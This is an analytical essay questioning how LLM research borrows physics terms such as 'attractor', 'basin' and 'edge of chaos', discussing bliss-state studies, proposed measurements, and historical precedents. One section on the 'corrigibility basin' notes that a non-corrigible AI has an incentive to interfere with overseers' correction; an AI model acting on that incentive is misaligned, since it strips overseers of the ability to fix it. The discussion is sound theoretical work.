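The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* is typical of what the second premise describes. Two copies of a model talked for 30 turns after a prompt such as "talk about anything". Copies of GPT 5.2 ended up revising a "Growth Contract" and asking each other for details that neither could supply. The post concludes that different models have different attractor states, but the conversations show only where the models ended up, not whether they would return there after an interruption.

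Other researchers have tested for more. Fernando and Guitchounts perturbed the residual stream, Kaplanski inserted foreign text into loops, and Huang and colleagues ran their models for far more steps than in training. Anthropic's system card also reports that in automated safety tests, where Claude Opus 4 had a specific task or role, about 13% of interactions reached the bliss state within 50 turns. These conversations began very differently from friendly small talk, so this is some evidence that the model can reach the state from varied starting points.

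However, the premise applies to many studies, not all, and the tests of return have mostly supported weaker claims than the word "attractor" suggests. The residual stream recovered only from early pushes, and few of Kaplanski's displaced loops went back to their old cluster. The best evidence came from models that reuse their layers, where the definition fits anyway. The system card reports that when the copies could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the bliss state appeared. That state may therefore last partly because the usual setup doesn't let the models stop.

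### From "attractor-like" to "attractor"

To see whether readers accept more than a study measured, we can follow one series of papers and posts that cite one another.

| Source | What it measured | How it describes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Themes, words and emojis in conversations between two copies | "a remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state" |
| *Mapping LLM attractor states*, February 2026 | Clusters of single answers to one question | "tentatively, attractors", and later in the post "the attractor" |
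| Ko and Geiping, June 2026 | Where debates between models ended | "attractor-like" in the method and results, "model-specific attractors" in the abstract |
| Lopez-Sola and colleagues, November 2026 | Phases and endpoints of their own dialogues | Ko and Geiping "showed" that conversations "settle into model-specific attractors" |

In their abstract, Ko and Geiping first ask whether discussions show "attractor-like" behaviour, but two sentences later they drop the qualification and report finding "model-specific attractors". Lopez-Sola and colleagues repeat the stronger wording. Bricknell's post similarly starts by tentatively calling clusters attractors, and later has a section on predicting which attractor a conversation will activate.

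The system card's figure also changed in Ko and Geiping's account. They give more than 90% for the whole progression to symbols, but the card's 90% to 100% is for interactions in which the copies soon began to explore consciousness or their own existence. The card gives no percentage for the later stage, saying only that "most" conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity by turn 30. In its sample of 200 conversations, even the most widespread emoji appeared in only 65.5%.

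Lopez-Sola and colleagues detect the bliss state using six phases adapted from earlier work by a group called Recursive Labs. The phases seem to come from *Mapping Claude's Spiritual Bliss Attractor*, a forum post that treats the state as an attractor from the start and describes six phases leading to it.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran their own dialogues and are cautious about whether the bliss state makes models safer, so it would be unfair to conclude that their study rests on a misreading. Abstracts and citations have to be short, so dropping the "-like" from "attractor-like" doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

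The third premise has better evidence when a reader draws a conclusion that only the word supports. In *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, Kelly discusses Geshkovski and colleagues' proof that clusters of tokens can last exponentially long. Kelly describes a metastable state as one "from which escape requires crossing a barrier" and infers that text generation should show barriers too. "Metastable" usually has that meaning in physics, but the clusters in the proof have no barrier between them.

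We can't tell from one case how common such inferences are. An experiment could measure this directly by giving two groups of researchers the same results, using the word "attractor" for one group and "cluster" for the other. If the first group were more confident that a disturbed model would return, the third premise would have good support.

### Is a mode of behaviour harder to leave than to enter?

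Kelly also gives the best defence of the vocabulary, which is that it leads people to ask questions they would otherwise miss. Suppose a model has started to apologise, refuse or write formally. Kelly argues that existing accounts of language models give us no way to ask whether such a mode is harder to leave than to enter. These accounts describe next-token probabilities, circuits, or beliefs and intentions. To investigate the question, Kelly proposes the asymmetry coefficient

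A = R_out / R_in.

R_in is the length of the shortest steering vector that moves the model into the mode within a fixed number of tokens, and R_out is the length of the shortest one that moves it out. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, detects whether the model is in the mode. Kelly compares four explanations of why modes persist.

| Explanation | Predicted A | How the model leaves the mode |
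|---|---|---|
| Each token follows from the text so far | About 1 | Gradually |
| Training reinforced entering the mode more than leaving it | Above 1, but only for modes that alignment training shaped, such as refusal | Gradually |
| Text already written in the mode reinforces it | Above 1 | Gradually |
| The mode is an attractor | Above 1 for modes of all kinds | Suddenly, once the push passes a threshold |

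Kelly proposes this but reports no measurements. One merit of the proposal is that some results would count against attractors. For example, if A were about 1 everywhere, Kelly would conclude that we don't need them.

That conclusion would be a mistake, because a system can have two attractors and an A of exactly 1. We can add a steady push h to our earlier example:

x → tanh(2x + h)

If the state starts at the attractor at 0.957, a push of −0.5 moves it only to about 0.80, and it returns to 0.957 when the push ends. A push of −0.55 moves it to about −0.99, and it settles at −0.957 when the push ends. Switching the state from the positive side to the negative side takes a push stronger than about −0.533, and switching it back takes one stronger than about +0.533.

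The coefficient A mainly compares the mode with whatever lies outside it. If a verbose mode and a terse mode share a border, leaving one is the same as entering the other. A therefore can't be above 1 for both. If it is 2 for verbosity, it has to be 1/2 for terseness.

The threshold is better evidence of an attractor, as Kelly also argues, and so is what happens after the push ends. Kelly considers path dependence the strongest test, where two runs that reach the same state by different routes should differ in how hard they are to move. But a model will process two runs identically if they have exactly the same text and activations, whatever their history, so a difference could appear only if the probe missed part of the state. In our example, earlier pushes instead determine whether the state is at 0.957 or −0.957 when there is no push. Researchers could test for this by steering a model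 into a mode, removing the steering vector and checking whether the mode persists. They would also have to rule out Kelly's third explanation, that the text already written keeps the mode going.

Kelly's claim that nobody could ask this question without the vocabulary of dynamics seems too strong. The definition of A uses only steering vectors, a probe and a threshold, and it would pass McDermott's renaming test. It is plausible, though, that the vocabulary makes people more likely to think of the question. Akarlar called hallucination an attractor basin and compared how easily a patch could push runs into it and out of it, which is nearly Kelly's question. That comparison was worth making, although missing controls made the answer unreliable.

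This defence is a reason not to drop the words altogether, but it doesn't refute the four-step argument, because a word can prompt good experiments and still mislead people about existing results. The argument is strongest for claims about conversations, where researchers have mostly recorded endpoints, and weakest for terms such as "activation plateau" that experimenters have tied to a measurement.

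### The basin around corrigibility

In discussions of AI safety, "basin of attraction" can also describe systems that nobody has built yet. An AI is corrigible if it helps its overseers to correct it, or at least doesn't resist. Paul Christiano argued that there is a "broad basin of attraction" around corrigibility. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his argument that an agent will generally prefer to build other agents that share its preferences, so a distorted copy of the overseer's preferences is likely to stay distorted or drift further. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences, even if its own don't match them perfectly yet.

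The state here is the design of an AI, including its preferences, and one step of the update rule is the building of a successor. Suppose that d measures how far an AI's preferences are from its overseer's, and that building each successor adds a new error of 0.1. If every AI copies its own preferences, the rule is

d → d + 0.1,

and the distance keeps growing. If a corrigible AI also helps to remove half of the existing error, the rule becomes

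d → 0.5d + 0.1,

and d approaches 0.2 from any starting point. The basin has a boundary if AIs help with correction only while d is small enough.

In this case, "basin of attraction" has close to its strict meaning, because Christiano's claim is that errors shrink over repeated steps. This is a prediction about future AIs, and nobody has measured the factor of 0.5. A single number also leaves out that preferences can go wrong in many ways, only some of which the overseer may detect. Undetected errors would follow the first rule while the others followed the second, so the AI could become safer by every available measure and still drift away.

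People who talk about a corrigibility basin don't all have the same update rule in mind. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about engineers who test AI designs, find problems and fix them. Corrigibility matters here because an AI that lacks it generally has an incentive to interfere. On this reading, the engineers do most of the correcting, and the size of the basin depends on how well they find and understand faults. Christiano instead attributes much of the correction to the AI's own preferences. Someone could believe in one basin and not the other, so the phrase is clear only if we say who does the correcting.

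### The edge of chaos and the critical brain

Other fields have had to revise claims made with borrowed physics terms. In the 1980s, some researchers suggested that computation works best at the "edge of chaos", between rigid order and disorder. One test case was the cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update by the same rule. In the experiments, a cell's next value depended on the current values of the cell and its three neighbours on each side, so a rule was a table with 128 entries. The parameter λ was the share of entries that were 1.

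Norman Packard used simulated evolution to find rules that could tell whether a row started with more 1s or more 0s. The evolved rules clustered around two values of λ that Packard took to mark the edge of chaos. Melanie Mitchell, Peter Hraber and James Crutchfield ran a similar experiment in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (1993), but their evolved rules had λ values close to 1/2, well away from both of Packard's clusters.

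Mitchell and colleagues also had a simple reason to expect this. A table with mostly 0s tends to switch cells off, so it makes mistakes on rows that start with slightly more 1s than 0s. A table with mostly 1s makes the opposite mistakes. So good rules for this task should be fairly balanced, whatever their relation to chaos. They concluded that Packard's interpretation was wrong. This removed the best-known evidence that the edge of chaos matters for computation, but did not show that it never matters.

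The second precedent is still in dispute. In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported that bursts of activity in slices of rat cortex follow a power law: their frequency falls as a fixed power of their size. Systems at a critical point, such as a magnet about to lose its magnetisation, also produce power laws, so many researchers took the finding as a sign that the brain operates near one.

In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (2017), Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe challenged the inference that a network with power-law statistics is near a critical point. They found the same statistics in simulated networks that were far from one. The statistics remained when they replaced the neurons with independent random units, which can't have a collective transition because they don't interact.

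A short calculation shows how power laws can arise without criticality. Suppose that each burst ends at a constant rate r, and that r varies evenly between 0 and 1 from one burst to the next. The chance that a burst lasts longer than t is then

(1 − e⁻ᵗ)/t,

which is close to 1/t for large t. Bursts that last ten times as long are about ten times as rare, although nothing in the example interacts with anything else. Power laws in generated text are weak evidence of a critical temperature for the same reason. Nakaishi and colleagues' finding that their measures grow with text length is better evidence.

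In both cases, the borrowed theory implied the pattern researchers found, but so did a simpler explanation. The critics made progress by repeating the experiment or building a comparison system without the supposed cause. Interpretability researchers can usually do both more easily, because they can rerun a model as often as they like.

### How "temperature" became exact

A vague word can also become precise before anyone defines it properly. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how this happened with heat. People first had only their sense of hot and cold. They then built instruments in which a liquid or gas expanded when warmed. These agreed with the senses well enough that people began to trust the instruments over their senses when the two disagreed.

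Assigning numbers to temperatures was harder, because nobody could check whether mercury expands evenly as the temperature rises without a thermometer they already trusted. In the 1840s, Victor Regnault avoided this circularity by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave readings several degrees apart. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when they contained air at different densities, so Regnault preferred them. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat, and physicists used that theory to correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration.

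This history supports researchers who want to start with a loose word and refine it. But the word became more precise because people could compare instruments and gave up the ones that did badly. Applying Regnault's test to basins would mean repeating a measurement with a different embedding, clustering method or direction of disturbance. When Kaplanski changed the clustering, the share of runs that made a lasting move varied about fourfold, a larger difference than Regnault found between thermometers made of different kinds of glass. Researchers have not yet settled on a standard clustering method, as Regnault did on the air thermometer.

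### Grading the evidence

Farid has taken a step towards a common standard with a table that lists fifteen concepts from dynamics for each of the three ways of iterating a language model. Each of the 45 entries is marked as proved, measured or conjectured, or has a question mark if Farid found no study. Eleven have question marks, including phase transitions across layers. The two conjectures concern generated text. One is that prompts form basins according to whether they lead to repetition loops, and the other is that long coherent stretches of text are metastable.

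The table shows gaps in the evidence, and no other review we have discussed grades its evidence so openly. But the grades are easy to misread. "Proved" means proved for a model of the system, so the metastability of token clusters counts as proved although it is unsettled in trained transformers. "Measured" doesn't specify which part of the concept was measured. Farid marks basins in training as measured because the step size and batch size affect which minimum the weights reach, but that result doesn't locate a boundary. The table would be more useful if it also recorded whether each study tested for return, persistence or a boundary, and what it used for comparison.

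Shared controls, meaning cases where we already know the answer, would help with the last point. A test for basins should give a positive result for a Hopfield network with one stored pattern and a negative result for the rule x → x, which leaves every state unchanged. Some current measures would fail the second control. Ko and Geiping's basin score is never below 1, so it would report separate basins under x → x. Cherukuri and Varshney's test for separate groups of activations would also find a basin there if the starting states already formed two groups.

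Replication across models can't replace such controls, because a score that is positive for any data will be positive for every model. Replication is still valuable. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found the same effect in six model families, which makes a quirk of one model an unlikely explanation.

### Learning mechanics and crystals

A more ambitious approach is to build a theory from which the terms follow. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is emerging and propose to call it learning mechanics. It would describe training from first principles and make quantitative predictions that simple experiments can check. They also want it to be "humble", with explicit limits on where it applies. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and consider interpretability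 "largely a qualitative science" for now.

"Edge of stability" is an example of a well-supported physics term. Gradient descent with learning rate η is stable in a simple bowl only if the curvature is below 2/η. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that when networks train on the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature of the loss often rises to about 2/η and then stays near it, which they called the edge of stability. With a learning rate of 0.01, the predicted edge is a curvature of 200, and researchers can check whether training reaches it. The λ used for the similar-sounding "edge of chaos" never had a threshold this well founded.

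The measurements have also improved the description, a small example of the mutual correction that Chang describes. In a small transformer, Farid found several curvatures between 5% and 14% above 2/η, where the simple theory predicts instability, but the curvature along the steps that training took was equal to 2/η.

It is less clear whether learning mechanics can help with the terms that most need clarifying. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and they place the study of models' personality and goals furthest from it. So the theory may soon clarify "loss basin" and "phase transition", but understanding a "bliss attractor" would probably still require behavioural experiments.

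There is also more than one physical picture of the same data. *Crystals in NNs*, a forum post that its author labels exploratory, argues that learning resembles crystallisation more than it resembles magnetism or boiling. When a liquid cools, small crystals form by chance. A crystal of radius r changes the free energy by

4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³g,

where γ is the cost of each unit of surface and g is the gain from each unit of volume. Crystals smaller than the critical radius 2γ/g tend to dissolve, and larger ones tend to grow. The post suggests that a new ability may likewise appear suddenly once a small part of the network happens to implement enough of the solution. Different solutions to one task would correspond to the different crystals that one substance can form, such as diamond and graphite.

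Several of these parallels aren't specific to crystals. Bubbles in boiling water, for example, also have to pass a critical size. According to the post, crystals differ in having order over long distances, and for this to mean anything in a network, we would need to define the distance between its parts.

The picture can be tested. If an ability appears only after a rare event that is equally likely at every step, the waiting times across random seeds should follow an exponential distribution. With an average wait of 10,000 steps, about 10% of runs would gain the ability within the first 1,000 steps, and about 14% would still lack it after 20,000. If the ability instead builds up steadily, as Nanda and colleagues found in their grokking transformer, most runs should gain it at around the same time.
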